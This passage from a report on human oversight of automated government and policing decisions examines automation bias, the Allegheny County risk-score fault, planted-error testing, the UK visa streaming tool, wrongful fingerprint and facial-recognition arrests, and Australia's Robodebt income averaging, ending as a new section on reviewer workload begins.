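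### Algorithm aversion and selective adherence

Gaudeul and colleagues describe their participants' behaviour as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a system's advice in favour of one's own judgement, even when the system is more reliable. According to Beck and colleagues, Dietvorst and others (2015) found that people turned against algorithms after seeing them make mistakes, even when the algorithms did better than people overall.

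Rejecting correct advice can be as harmful as accepting wrong advice. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

Kahn and colleagues report that people in their experiment rejected right advice far more often than they followed wrong advice. By their count, cadets and the public alike rejected right advice in about 45 per cent of the easier AI rounds. That figure probably exaggerates people's aversion to the AI's advice. The AI was right in only about half of the rounds, so the figure would mean that people rejected roughly nine tenths of its right advice. Many of them had probably started with the right answer and had nothing to change. Berger and colleagues'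 data are better evidence because they separate out people who started with a wrong answer, most of whom still rejected the AI's right one.

The same person may trust a system in one case and reject it in the next, depending on whether its advice fits their existing beliefs. This is called selective adherence. Gaudeul and colleagues cite several studies of it, including one by Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in which public officials trusted AI recommendations that confirmed their professional judgement.

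Selective adherence can make decisions more accurate but less fair. Suppose a hiring system wrongly rejects 50 men and 50 women. A recruiter who expects men to be better is surprised by the rejected men and looks at them again. He corrects 60 per cent of the errors against men but only 20 per cent of those against women. His review reduces the errors from 100 to 60, but 20 men and 40 women remain wrongly rejected, so he has introduced an inequality that was absent from the system's errors.

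The Commission's experiment gives only weak support for selective adherence. Participants who said they preferred one type of applicant chose that type more often, but their preferences had the same influence with the fair AI, the generic AI and no AI. Gaudeul and colleagues nevertheless conclude that people followed the generic AI more often when it favored the type of applicant they preferred. That could happen without selective adherence, since someone who prefers men will often agree with an AI that favors men even if he ignores its advice.

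### Where the evidence conflicts

These studies may disagree partly because participants saw the advice at different times. Berger and colleagues' participants answered before seeing the advice, and they mostly kept their own answers. The Greek teachers saw the suggested grade before giving their own, and their grades stayed well short of the fair one. An officer who finds a recommendation at the top of a file is in the teachers' position. But order cannot be the whole explanation, because the European professionals also saw the AI's grades before choosing and gave them little weight. They were judging people, about whom they had their own preferences, and they believed they could assess things that the AI could not.

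Reviewers are also more likely to catch an error when they can check the answer. Participants in Beck and colleagues' study caught most copying errors but missed most errors of definition. The Greek teachers were an exception, since they could work out the fair grade by counting but still did not fully correct the suggestion.

The findings conflict on who is most likely to defer. The AI label had a clear effect only on teachers who felt confident with technology and on those with higher degrees, though the differences between groups are uncertain. The cadets knew more about AI than the public did and followed wrong advice less often. But when Kahn and colleagues adjusted for other factors, neither knowledge of AI nor trust in it predicted who would follow wrong advice.

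In Beck and colleagues' experiment, people with a more negative view of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, though they also rejected more correct figures. But four of the seven suggestions used to score them were wrong, so suspicion was justified more often than not. In an office where only 5 per cent of outputs were wrong, equally suspicious reviewers might reverse more correct decisions than wrong ones.

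Early mistakes may not make people more cautious either. When Beck and colleagues made the first three suggestions all wrong, participants treated the next seven much as they did when the first three were all right. The finding by Dietvorst and others suggests that the early errors should have made them warier, but they may not have noticed the errors, or they may have judged each figure separately. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants also made no meaningful difference, perhaps because the task was hard or the bonus was only 75 pence.

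The evidence on time pressure is also mixed. The pathologists relied more on the AI when they had to hurry. Rosbach and colleagues cite one earlier study that also found more reliance under time pressure and another that found less, and they suggest that the effect depends on the task.

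## What enables reviewers to catch errors?

The strongest evidence that reviewers can catch errors in real work comes from a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a software fault made some of the risk scores on staff's screens wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) uses the fault to examine how trained staff respond to wrong scores when a child's safety may depend on their decision, a test that nobody could ethically have set up on purpose.

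### The wrong scores in Allegheny County

When somebody reports that a child may be neglected, a call screener decides whether the county should investigate. From August 2016, a tool gave screeners a risk score from 1 to 20. One model predicted whether the authorities would remove the child from home, and another predicted whether the child would be reported again. The screener saw the highest score for any child in the case. If the removal score was 18 or more, the tool labelled the case a mandatory investigation, although a supervisor could still agree not to investigate.

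The models used county records, including a family's earlier contact with child welfare. Because of the fault, database queries sometimes returned zero when the record showed something else, so a parent with several earlier cases could appear to have none. Most of the wrong scores were therefore too low. The screeners did not know about the fault, but they had heard the call and could open the records, which were correct.

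The researchers recalculated the scores with the correct inputs and compared them with the screeners' decisions up to December 2017. They left out calls the county was legally required to investigate and calls about families already under investigation, which left 11,802 referrals.

Screeners investigated 66 per cent of cases that the tool labelled mandatory, but only 57 per cent of those it labelled mandatory by mistake. The difference was larger among cases with a middling score of 11 to 15. Screeners investigated almost 60 per cent of these when the score understated the risk, and around 30 per cent of the others. When the corrected score called for a mandatory investigation, screeners investigated about equally often whatever score they saw, even if the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low.

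Investigators' findings support the screeners' choices. In the middle group, investigators opened a child welfare case for more than half of the families whose risk the score had understated, compared with 15 per cent of the others. But investigators visited only the families that screeners had picked, so these figures don't cover children whom the screeners wrongly passed over.

The screeners could correct for a wrong score without noticing that it was wrong. If a family's earlier cases were missing from the calculation, they were still in its file, and anyone who read the file would have been more inclined to investigate. The file gave the screeners an independent ground. They also took the tool into account. After it was introduced, they investigated more of the highest-risk cases and fewer of the low-risk ones, while the overall investigation rate stayed at about 45 per cent.

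Reviewers were less successful when the score was too high. They investigated overstated cases less often than correctly scored ones only in the highest band, and they still investigated 57 per cent of the cases mistakenly labelled mandatory. Some of those investigations may have been right despite the wrong label, since a family with a corrected score of 17 may well need a visit. The study therefore doesn't show how many errors reviewers missed, and it cannot supply a detection rate for the error formula.

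Many of the score errors were also mild. The corrected score is only a prediction, and it sometimes differed from the original because the county had since learned more about who was involved. The study was retrospective, so the cases with wrong scores may have differed from the rest in other ways. In a longer version of *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) used regression analysis and reached the same main conclusion. They also found slight automation bias when a screener needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

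### Correcting cases without repairing the fault

The fault lasted until February 2019, about two and a half years after the tool's launch. The screeners' correct judgments in that time did not fix the tool, so later families with the same kind of record could still get wrong scores. *Keeping an Eye on AI* distinguishes real-time oversight, in which a person corrects single outputs, from systemic oversight, in which people watch results across many cases and retrain or redesign the system. Allegheny's screeners did real-time oversight well, but they did not discover the fault through it.

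Screeners had little chance of finding the fault, because they saw a score without the inputs behind it. A screener who investigated a family with a score of 12 would have thought she disagreed with the tool about the risk. If screeners had recorded their reasons, an analyst who noticed forty overrides in a month, all citing earlier child welfare cases, would have known which input to check. De-Arteaga and colleagues think screeners might have spotted the fault if the tool had displayed its inputs. But they add that screeners might instead have trusted the display and stopped opening the records, which would have made their decisions worse.

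An agency can also look for faults by checking a sample of past decisions. The EDPS recommends using the results to update the system and sampling more heavily where risk is high or the system's output is uncertain. It warns that these checks come after the decisions have taken effect and leave errors outside the sample uncorrected. An agency that finds a fault this way therefore has to repair the system and search for other cases the fault affected.

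### Conditions for effective review

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest three main reasons for the screeners' success. The screeners still had access to the call and the original records, had learned to assess cases before the tool existed, and had the authority to disagree with it. The researchers could not vary any of these conditions, so they offer them as likely explanations based on the data and on talks with county staff.

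The screeners also had time. A call took 25 to 35 minutes on average, including the report to the supervisor (Cheng and Chouldechova 2022, *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*). Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025, *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*) gave small groups of psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI's grades for 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many participants tried to check everything and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to focus on borderline grades or the kinds of answer the AI graded badly.

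*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025), a randomised trial in another US child protection agency, supports the value of access and authority. Teams of about five social workers saw a similar score for some reported families and not for others, in a sample of 4,681. They could consult the usual records and were free to disregard the score. Children in the group with scores had 21 per cent fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated no more families overall. Notes from the teams' discussions suggest that the score led workers to pay more attention to information it left out, such as recent changes in a family's circumstances. Grimon and Mills estimate that workers with the score also did better than the score would have done alone, but they could not test this directly because the agency could not legally let an algorithm decide by itself. The trial did not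 test what workers did with wrong scores.

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, set out a general theory. They argue that a reviewer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions:

- Causal power: she can change the output or its effects.
- Epistemic access: she knows enough about the situation to recognise a risk and choose the right response.
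- Self-control: she can decide on an action and carry it out, which she may be unable to do if she is exhausted or too bored to concentrate.
- Fitting intentions: she wants to reduce the risk.

Allegheny's records and their own training gave the screeners epistemic access, and their authority gave them causal power. Reviewers who have both can still fail if they don't meet Sterz and colleagues' other two conditions. For example, some of the recruiters and bankers in Gaudeul and colleagues' experiment did not intend to put fairness ahead of their employer's wishes.

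The EDPS adopts these conditions but replaces self-control with "agency", meaning that the reviewer must be able to override the system when appropriate. An exhausted officer lacks self-control but may have full authority to override. The EDPS deals with exhaustion separately, by asking employers for reasonable hours and enough time for each review. Agency better describes what is missing when an officer is afraid to use a power he has on paper. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups. Advisers could formally change the result, but some local managers discouraged them from doing so, and others forbade it.

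Sterz and colleagues would treat those two groups of advisers differently. They call an override a pseudo-option if a manager forbids it or the office never acts on it, and it gives the adviser no causal power. An override that will only annoy the manager is a real option, however unattractive. The distinction makes sense in theory, but a misclassified job seeker is no better off if her adviser has a real option and is afraid to use it. The EDPS is therefore right to make the absence of fear a separate condition.

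Authority may also affect how much reviewers know, because people who cannot change a decision have little reason to study it. In an experiment involving a drone crash, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less connected to the crash, than those who had one. But this finding concerns how participants felt, and they may have known just as much.

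An agency can use these conditions to work out why its reviews fail, but not to predict how many errors its officers will catch. Sterz and colleagues require "sufficient" knowledge and power and deliberately leave the amount open, because it depends on the setting. An agency could conclude that it meets all four conditions while its officers catch only 40 per cent of errors.

### Loss of skill

If Allegheny's screeners did well because they had learned the job without the tool, people hired later might do worse. Cheng and Chouldechova compared senior screeners, who had each handled at least 300 referrals before the tool arrived and 300 afterwards, with juniors who had only worked with it. The juniors' decisions followed the scores more closely, but the researchers found no evidence that experience made screeners better at compensating for wrong scores.

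This is mildly reassuring, though the fault may not have produced enough serious errors to reveal a difference. It is also weak evidence about whether people lose skills they once had. To learn that, researchers would have to test the same reviewers over several years of working with a tool. The EDPS cites the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, and attributes the pilots' failure to take over partly to their reliance on automation they did not understand well enough.

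Knowing how to do the underlying task seems to help people catch errors, so losing that skill would matter. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) gave 36 people six tasks each to do with an AI agent: two with an obvious defect, two with a hidden one and two with none. Participants who rated themselves better at Python, a programming language, oversaw the agent more effectively, but those who had used such agents more often did not. An agency that teaches its officers to operate a system but not to assess a claim may therefore be training them in the wrong skill.

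*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) cites research in which novices followed even poor advice, while experts discounted advice that was better than their own judgement. An expert reviewer may therefore catch more errors than a novice but also override more correct decisions.

Officers can preserve their skill by deciding some cases without the system, which would also show whether that skill was declining. But this takes longer, and if the system is more accurate than the officers, the people whose cases they practise on will bear the extra mistakes.

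### Deciding before seeing the output

An agency can ask the officer to record his own decision before it shows him the system's. Sterz and colleagues report that making people think about a case first seems to reduce anchoring somewhat, although people accept the system less readily. Fogliato and colleagues say that trials of this and similar measures have had mixed results.

One reason may be that people become attached to their first answer. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) analysed 206 answers from 27 people who had first disagreed with an AI. Each one-point rise in their initial confidence, on a five-point scale, lowered the odds that they would switch by about 42 per cent. The analysis allowed for whether the person and the AI were right, so accuracy alone doesn't explain why confident people kept their answers. The size of the effect is uncertain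 because there were few participants and the analysis wasn't planned in advance. But the result fits Berger and colleagues' data, in which people who started with a wrong answer usually rejected the AI's right one.

Deciding first doesn't fully protect professionals from bad advice either. In Rosbach and colleagues' experiment, pathologists judged every image without the AI before seeing its estimate, and still sometimes adopted a wrong suggestion. None of them saw the AI's estimate first, so the experiment cannot show whether deciding first helped.

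The main drawback is the time it takes, since the officer has to do the whole task himself and the agency loses much of what it hoped to save. The agency could limit the measure to decisions that would do serious harm if wrong, such as stopping a payment. It would also get a record of how often officers change their minds after seeing the output, which the EDPS suggests using to detect automation bias.

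### Explanations that make checking cheaper

*Show me the evidence* (2026) distinguishes measures that encourage people to consider the evidence for themselves from measures that help them understand the system, such as explanations of its outputs. An explanation can be clear and still be useless for catching errors. If the screen shows only "monthly earnings of £1,800 exceed the limit", the officer understands why the system would stop the payment but has no reason to doubt it. If it shows two payments of £900 on the same day, from employers with nearly the same name, he can see in seconds that one payment was probably counted twice.

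Trials on professionals show that brief, easily understood explanations can do harm. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients in written case descriptions. When a wrong recommendation came with such an explanation, the clinicians chose the right treatment less often.

*AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with members of the public on questions about tutoring. When the AI was wrong, both groups made more mistakes with its suggestions than without them, whether it gave only a label or added written reasoning or highlighted passages. With the label alone, the tutors were wrong 66 per cent of the time and the public 75.5 per cent. With written reasoning alone, the two groups no longer differed significantly, so a persuasive argument may have reduced the benefit of the tutors' expertise. Highlighting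 the relevant passages had no notable effect on over-reliance, although it ought to make checking easier.

Other research is more favourable to explanations. The EDPS cites Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), whose results suggest that explanations can reduce automation bias when the task is hard, the explanation is simple and people have something to gain from being right. This is plausible if people check whenever they think the benefit outweighs the effort. If so, an explanation will do little for an officer who could already check easily or who has no reason to care.

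### Warnings on uncertain cases

A system that estimates probabilities can warn the reviewer when it is unsure. Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *Unequal Uncertainty*, analyse a version that measures uncertainty by entropy. If the system gives one of two outcomes a probability of p, the entropy is:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is highest, at 1, when the two outcomes are equally likely, and falls to 0 when one outcome has a probability of 100 per cent. An agency that set the threshold at 0.8 would put a yellow flag on every case with a probability between about 24 and 76 per cent.

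Instead of warning reviewers that a prediction is uncertain, a system can hide it and let the reviewer decide alone. Sargeant and colleagues argue that warnings are safer under UK discrimination law. Systems are often less certain about groups that are rare in their data, so hiding uncertain predictions would send more people from those groups through a slower and less consistent process. Warnings would also be more common for these groups, but the reviewer would still see the prediction. This argument is a legal one, and Sargeant and colleagues describe the effect of warnings on the quality of decisions as uncertain.

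The EDPS recommends showing reviewers how confident a system is. It bases this advice on a study of 27 radiologists whose accuracy dropped when an AI gave them wrong suggestions about mammograms. That result shows that wrong suggestions can mislead reviewers, but not that confidence scores would prevent it.

A warning helps only if the system tends to assign low confidence to its wrong predictions. In Allegheny, the models received a zero and had no way to detect that the true number was higher, so they could have assigned high confidence to a badly understated risk. Reviewers who learn to look for yellow flags may also check the unflagged cases less carefully.

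Sterz and colleagues describe a stricter use of uncertainty, called conformal prediction. The system proposes a set of answers that contains the right one with some minimum probability, say 95 per cent. If the set has only one answer, the system decides. Otherwise, a person chooses from the set. In experiments, this improved accuracy on certain tasks. But when the right answer is missing from the set, which could happen in up to 5 per cent of cases in this example, the person cannot choose it.

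### Reasons for agreement and disagreement

Agencies often require an officer to explain an override but not an approval. Sterz and colleagues suspect that this deters people who know an output is wrong but doubt they can justify overriding it in a report. They did not test the idea, but two results are consistent with it. In Beck and colleagues' online study, participants missed more errors when they had to type in a correction, and Allegheny's screeners showed slight automation bias where they needed a supervisor's approval to depart from the recommendation. The EDPS nevertheless suggests that operators might have to explain why they reject an output, but does not suggest the same for accepting one.

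Requiring officers to give a reason whether they approve or override a decision would remove the incentive to approve. It might also make them more careful, since De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which people showed less automation bias when they had to account for their decisions. None of these studies tested equal requirements on professionals or the public.

Requiring written reasons for approvals as well as overrides would add a lot of work. In the first example of review rates, the officer approved 9,610 outputs and overrode 390. If each reason takes two minutes to write, explaining the overrides takes 13 hours and explaining the approvals takes another 320. Officers with that much to write would probably start pasting in the same sentence. A shorter question, such as which document they compared with the system's figure, would take less time and be harder to answer without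 checking the document.

### Planting known errors

Airport security staff search X-ray images for weapons that almost never appear. To keep them alert, software called Threat Image Projection inserts images of fake threats at unpredictable moments and immediately shows screeners whether they spotted them. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) suggests using the same method for people who review automated decisions. It describes the method's use with professional screeners but gives no trial results from benefits offices or similar settings.

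Planting errors would make mistakes more common in the files the officer sees. If an agency had 100 wrong outputs among 10,000 and added 420 planted ones, about 5 per cent of his files would be wrong instead of 1 per cent. He would probably catch more of the real errors, but he might also reverse more correct decisions. The immediate feedback is important because it might teach him to tell wrong outputs from right ones. The EDPS cites research in which exposure to a system's failures during training reduced automation bias.

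Planted errors also let an agency measure the share of errors its officers catch. Without them, it would have to establish the truth in every case. If an officer finds 40 of 100 planted errors, his true detection rate for errors of that kind is probably between 30 and 50 per cent. The agency should also include some outputs that it has verified as correct, because otherwise an officer who rejected everything would get a perfect score. It must remove every planted error before it reaches a real claimant.

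A test with planted errors measures only how well reviewers catch the kinds of error the agency plants. Beck and colleagues' participants were much better at catching wrong digits than errors of definition, so an agency that planted only wrong digits could badly overestimate how well its reviewers catch errors.

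## Which errors escape even a careful reviewer?

A reviewer who catches every error planted to test him can still miss real ones, even if he is alert, knows the work, has enough time and is free to disagree. Some errors never reach him, and others reach him in a file where everything he can check is correct. More training would do little to help him catch these errors, and the agency would have to find them by some other means.

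### Cases the system leaves unflagged

A reviewer who sees only flagged cases can discover a system's false alarms but not the cases it missed. Daly, in *Algorithms, Administrative Law and Administrative Justice*, quotes a Guardian report on British councils that used algorithms to pick out benefit claims for staff to double-check. One council found that its system often flagged low-risk claims as high-risk. Staff could notice this from the flagged claims, but they could not tell from those claims how many false claims the system had missed.

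Until August 2020, UK visa officers decided applications that Home Office software called the "streaming tool" had already rated red, amber or green. According to UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration "Streaming Tool" before Judicial Review* (2020), the rating set how much scrutiny an application needed. Officers had to spend more time on red applications and had to justify approving one to a more senior colleague. About 99.5 per cent of green applications succeeded, compared with 48.59 per cent of red ones. Nationality was one factor in the rating, and people of certain "suspect" nationalities automatically got a red.

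An officer with a green application had little reason to search it for problems. If the tool had rated it green by mistake, he would probably approve it, and perhaps nobody would ever find out. He would not have been careless, because he would have given the file as much attention as his employer wanted.

Careful review of the red applications could even make the ratings look more accurate than they were. Suppose 1,000 people apply from each of two countries, and 100 applications from each should be refused. The tool rates one country red and the other green. Officers study the red applications closely and find 80 of the 100 bad ones, but they check the green ones quickly and find only 10. They refuse no good applications, so all 90 refusals are correct, but the refusal rate is 8 per cent for the red country and 1 per cent for the green one.

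The Home Office counted refusals as "adverse events", and a nationality with many of them could end up on the suspect list. In this example, the red country looks eight times as risky as the green one, although the two are identical. The officers' correct refusals have helped to keep the red country on the list. An auditor who looked only at red files would also conclude that officers catch 80 per cent of bad applications, when they catch 45 per cent across both countries.

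The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a campaign group, challenged the tool with the help of Foxglove, a legal non-profit. Foxglove argued that a red rating led officers to give too much weight to unfavourable evidence, and pointed to the gap in success rates. The gap does not prove this, since a tool that was good at finding weak applications would also produce one. A 2017 report by the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration supported Foxglove better, calling the tool a "de facto decision-making tool". The Home Office denied that the tool discriminated, and withdrew it before a court could rule.

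The Home Office could have tested the ratings by having officers scrutinise a random sample of green applications as closely as they normally did red ones. In the example, they would refuse about 16 of 200 green applications instead of the usual 2. The Home Office could also have hidden the colour from some officers. If red applications succeeded more often when officers could not see the rating, the rating itself was influencing decisions.

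Daly contrasts the British tool with a Canadian one that sorts some visa applications by complexity instead of by likely result. An officer who receives a complex file has no obvious reason to expect a refusal. But the Canadian system automatically finds applicants with the simplest files eligible, so officers who work only on the complex files cannot catch mistakes in the simple ones.

### Evidence that the error helped to choose

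A conscientious reviewer checks a recommendation against other evidence. That will not help if the error has also determined which evidence he sees.

In March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed almost 200 people. Spanish police recovered a fingerprint from a bag of detonators. An FBI computer search of millions of prints produced 20 candidates, including Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General recounts that an FBI examiner compared the prints in detail and concluded that Mayfield had left the print on the bag. A second examiner and a unit chief agreed. After the FBI arrested Mayfield in May, a court-appointed expert agreed too. But the print belonged to Ouhnane Daoud, an Algerian man whom Spanish police identified about two weeks after the arrest. Mayfield spent 14 days in custody.

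The search had worked as designed. It looked for the prints most like the mark, and since Daoud's were not in the database, the closest ones belonged to other people. Suppose one person in ten million has a print similar enough to this mark to mislead an expert. If detectives found a suspect through his phone records and his print was that similar, it would be unlikely to be a coincidence. But a search of 50 million people would turn up about five such prints by chance. An examiner who compares one of them with the mark will find the two remarkably similar, because the computer selected the print for its similarity.

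Experience with other mistakes supports this. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Assessment of the Causes of the Fingerprint Misidentification* cites an examiner who spent 14 years on a board that investigated such errors. He had come across 25 to 30 false identifications, and all but one began with a computer search. These figures don't give an error rate, because nobody counted how many correct identifications began the same way.

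Seeing Mayfield's print also changed how the first examiner read the mark. He had noted seven features before the search. Afterwards he reinterpreted five of them, making them more consistent with Mayfield's print, although his original readings of four of the five had been right. He eventually listed 15 points of agreement. Ten were features of Daoud's finger that happened to resemble Mayfield's, and the other five did not exist on Daoud's finger.

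The experts disagreed about why the later checks failed. Some members of an international panel convened by the FBI thought the second and third reviews were tainted because the reviewers knew the first examiner's conclusion. The unit chief admitted that knowing it had influenced him. The Office of the Inspector General did not find enough evidence that the FBI's checking procedure had caused the error, partly because the court's expert, who had no FBI colleagues to contradict, had reached the same conclusion. But he also knew the FBI's answer, so his agreement does not show that a reviewer who didn't know it would have made the same mistake.

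Better work could have prevented the error. The whole upper left part of the mark did not fit Mayfield's finger, and the examiners attributed the mismatch to a separate touch, possibly by somebody else. *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2011), by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, describes how the FBI has since changed its methods. Examiners must record what they see in a mark before they look at any known print, and must use a second photograph to record features they notice afterward. If they identify only one print in a case, a colleague from another team repeats the work without knowing the result. The colleague receives photographs instead of images from the search screen, because the screen images would reveal that a computer had found the match.

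These rules would have preserved the first examiner's correct readings, but the two men's prints would still have been just as similar. Evidence from elsewhere might have done more to expose the mistake. The FBI's investigation found nothing that specifically linked Mayfield to the attacks, and in April the Spanish police reported that his prints did not match. The FBI's examiners replied two days later that they were "absolutely confident", before they had found out why the Spanish police disagreed.

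Police in Detroit made a similar mistake with a photo lineup. In October 2018 somebody stole five watches from a shop, and in March 2019, according to Michigan Public (2020), police arranged a facial recognition search using an image from the security video. The search returned an old driving-licence photo of Robert Williams. According to the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023) in Williams's lawsuit against the city, a detective then showed a security consultant for the shop six photos, including Williams's current licence photo. The consultant had not witnessed the theft and, WGCU (2020) reports, picked Williams based on the footage. Police arrested Williams in January 2020 and held him for about 30 hours.

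The line-up largely repeated the computer's comparison, though it looked like independent grounds for the arrest. The software had searched for a face like the one in the video, and the consultant then looked for one among six photos. Suppose a witness picks the suspect 70 per cent of the time when he is the thief. If police found the suspect without using his appearance, the witness might pick him one time in six when he is innocent, and a pick would raise the probability of guilt from 50 to about 81 per cent. If software chose him for his resemblance to the thief, the witness might pick him 60 per cent of the time when he is innocent, and a pick would raise the probability only to about 54 per cent, however honest and attentive the witness is.

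The two sides disagree about what else the police did. Good Morning America quotes a department spokeswoman who said the investigator had reviewed video, interviewed witnesses and held a line-up. The complaint says detectives collected no fingerprints or DNA and took no statements from people who were in the shop during the theft. It also says Williams was driving home from work outside Detroit at the time. His whereabouts would have been better evidence than another comparison of faces, because the software had already selected him for looking like the thief.

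The city settled in 2024 without admitting liability. The agreement, attached to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024), forbids police from arresting someone based on a match and a line-up unless they have other reliable evidence. They also need an independent reason to suspect someone before they hold the line-up. The officer running it must not know which photo shows the suspect, and nobody may tell the witness about the match.

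Two examiners and a supervisor must approve every match before investigators receive it. This could catch a careless comparison, but all three are looking at the same pair of faces. No amount of comparison can find the real suspect if their photo is not in the database, and any match is then false. The new rules require each report to investigators to include this warning.

Detroit's police now rarely use facial recognition. They used it 28 times in 2024, according to Deadline Detroit's *Detroit Police Department's use of facial recognition dramatically down*. Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police* reports nine searches in 2025, only one of which produced a lead. The department attributes the fall to its stricter policies, according to BridgeDetroit. Fewer searches mean fewer chances to arrest the wrong person, but one lead in a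 year is too few to show how well the new checks detect a false match.

### A wrong rule, correctly applied

An officer who faithfully applies a wrong rule will uphold the errors it causes every time, and an agency that assessed his work against the same rule would find no mistakes.

Income averaging in Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how ordinary a file with such an error can look. Suppose a casual worker is on one employer's books all year. She works for 13 fortnights at A$2,000 each and claims a benefit for the other 13, in which she truthfully declares no earnings. The tax office has her yearly total of A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar above A$300 (a simplified rule), the agency will calculate that it overpaid her by A$350 in each of the 13 fortnights she claimed, and she will appear to owe A$4,550.

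An officer could phone the employer and confirm the employee's name, dates of employment and total pay. But he would find the mistake only if he asked what she had earned in each fortnight, and he had no reason to ask because the rule used the average instead.

Income averaging gives roughly the right answer for people with steady wages, so an officer who tested the rule on a few of them would find nothing wrong. It works badly for people without standard full-time hours, particularly students, whose academic year does not match the tax year. An expert who reported to the royal commission on robodebt explains this in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*.

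The royal commission, a public inquiry, reported in July 2023. It found that the robodebt scheme produced inaccurate results and did not follow the Social Security Act's provisions for calculating income, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission Overview of Final Report* (2024). In her preface, reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the commissioner called income averaging without other evidence "patently unreliable". Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude* puts the unlawful debts at A$1.73 billion, raised against more than 400,000 people.

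Some reviewers did catch the error, on the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which could ask whether the law allowed averaging at all. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* says numerous tribunal decisions rejected the method, yet the scheme continued until 2019. Each decision helped the person who had appealed, but the agency kept using the rule for everyone else. The Robodebt Royal Commission's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* records that the agency stopped raising debts solely from averages in November 2019 and later reduced all debts based wholly or partly on averaging to zero.

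The agency could have exposed the fault more easily by comparing the averages with fortnightly payslips for a random sample of debts. A sample with enough casual workers and students would have revealed it almost at once. A lawyer could have found it by comparing the rule with the Act. Somebody also needed to collect the tribunal's decisions and check what the lost cases had in common. The commission wanted agencies to publish the rules and algorithms in their automated systems so that independent experts could examine them, according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*.

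Publication would help most where officers cannot see the rule themselves. *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules* (Talbert, 2026) discusses a program that US disability examiners must use when they first decide a claim. The program takes them through a series of screens and produces the explanation that courts later read. In one update, the Social Security Administration changed the program so that examiners could no longer use a particular rule to direct a decision, but did not change the regulation.

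Talbert worries that software of this kind can close off a line of reasoning that the law allows. The examiner may never think of it, and a judge who reads the explanation will not know it is missing. He does not show that the update led to any wrong decisions, so his example shows only that such an error would be hard to see. To find one, an agency could ask experienced examiners to decide some claims on paper, using the regulations alone, and compare their reasons with the program's.

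### Errors that show only across many decisions

A bias can be too small for anyone to notice in a single file and still change the results for a whole group. Suppose a public employer uses a model to score job applicants out of 100 and recommends everyone who scores at least 60. 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply. The scores they deserve follow the same bell curve in both groups, with an average of 60 and a standard deviation of 10. The model scores the men correctly but gives every woman three points too few.

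Suppose a reviewer with perfect judgment reads every application. Competent people often differ by up to five points on the same applicant, so he overrides the model only when its score is more than five points from the one he thinks right. He finds that the model scores the men correctly and the women three points too low. Because three points is within the normal range of opinion, he approves every score.

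| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Deserve at least 60 | 500 | 500 |
| Receive at least 60 | 500 | 382 |
| Wrongly rejected | 0 | 118 |

Each of the 118 women deserved a score between 60 and 63 but received one between 57 and 60. The reviewer could defend any one of these rejections as a close call, but the employer would find it much harder to explain why all the close calls went against women.

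One reviewer might not see enough cases to notice a gap between men and women. If he handled 20 of each, he would approve about ten men and eight women on average, but more than a quarter of the time he would approve at least as many women as men. With 1,000 of each, a gap as large as 118 approvals would occur by chance less than once in a million times.

A gap in approval rates does not prove that a model is biased, because the groups may differ in experience or qualifications. The employer could test for bias by asking people to rescore a sample of applications without knowing the applicants' sex or the model's scores. Suppose these scorers' errors are random, with a standard deviation of five points. A three-point difference on one application would mean very little, but over 100 women the random error in the average shrinks to half a point, so an average difference of three points would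 be obvious. The employer could also compare the work of people it hired with scores just above 60. If the model scored women too low, those women should do better on average than the men, because they deserved about three points more.

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement, which detains people it may deport, removed "release" from the recommendations its risk assessment tool could make. Talbert cites a study that estimated the change had cut releases by half. This effect was visible only in the totals, because an officer reading one detainee's file could find reasons for detention without knowing whether the old version would have recommended release. The fall in releases doesn't show whether the extra detentions were errors, which depends on the law and on the people detained. But the agency could have used the fall to identify which decisions to examine again.

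## How does review become rubber-stamping, and how can it be recognised?

An agency can turn a capable officer into a rubber stamp by sending him more files than he can check. If a proper check takes four minutes, he can check 105 files in a seven-hour day. If the agency expects 300 decisions a day, he has to decide the other 195 without checking them, and the quickest decision is to approve. Even if he found every error in the files he checked, he would catch only about 35 per cent of all errors, unless he could tell in advance which files needed his attention.

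Automation bias might lower that figure further, but the officer in this example has none. His employer has limited what he can catch, and training him to be more sceptical would not raise that limit.

### When output outgrows the reviewers

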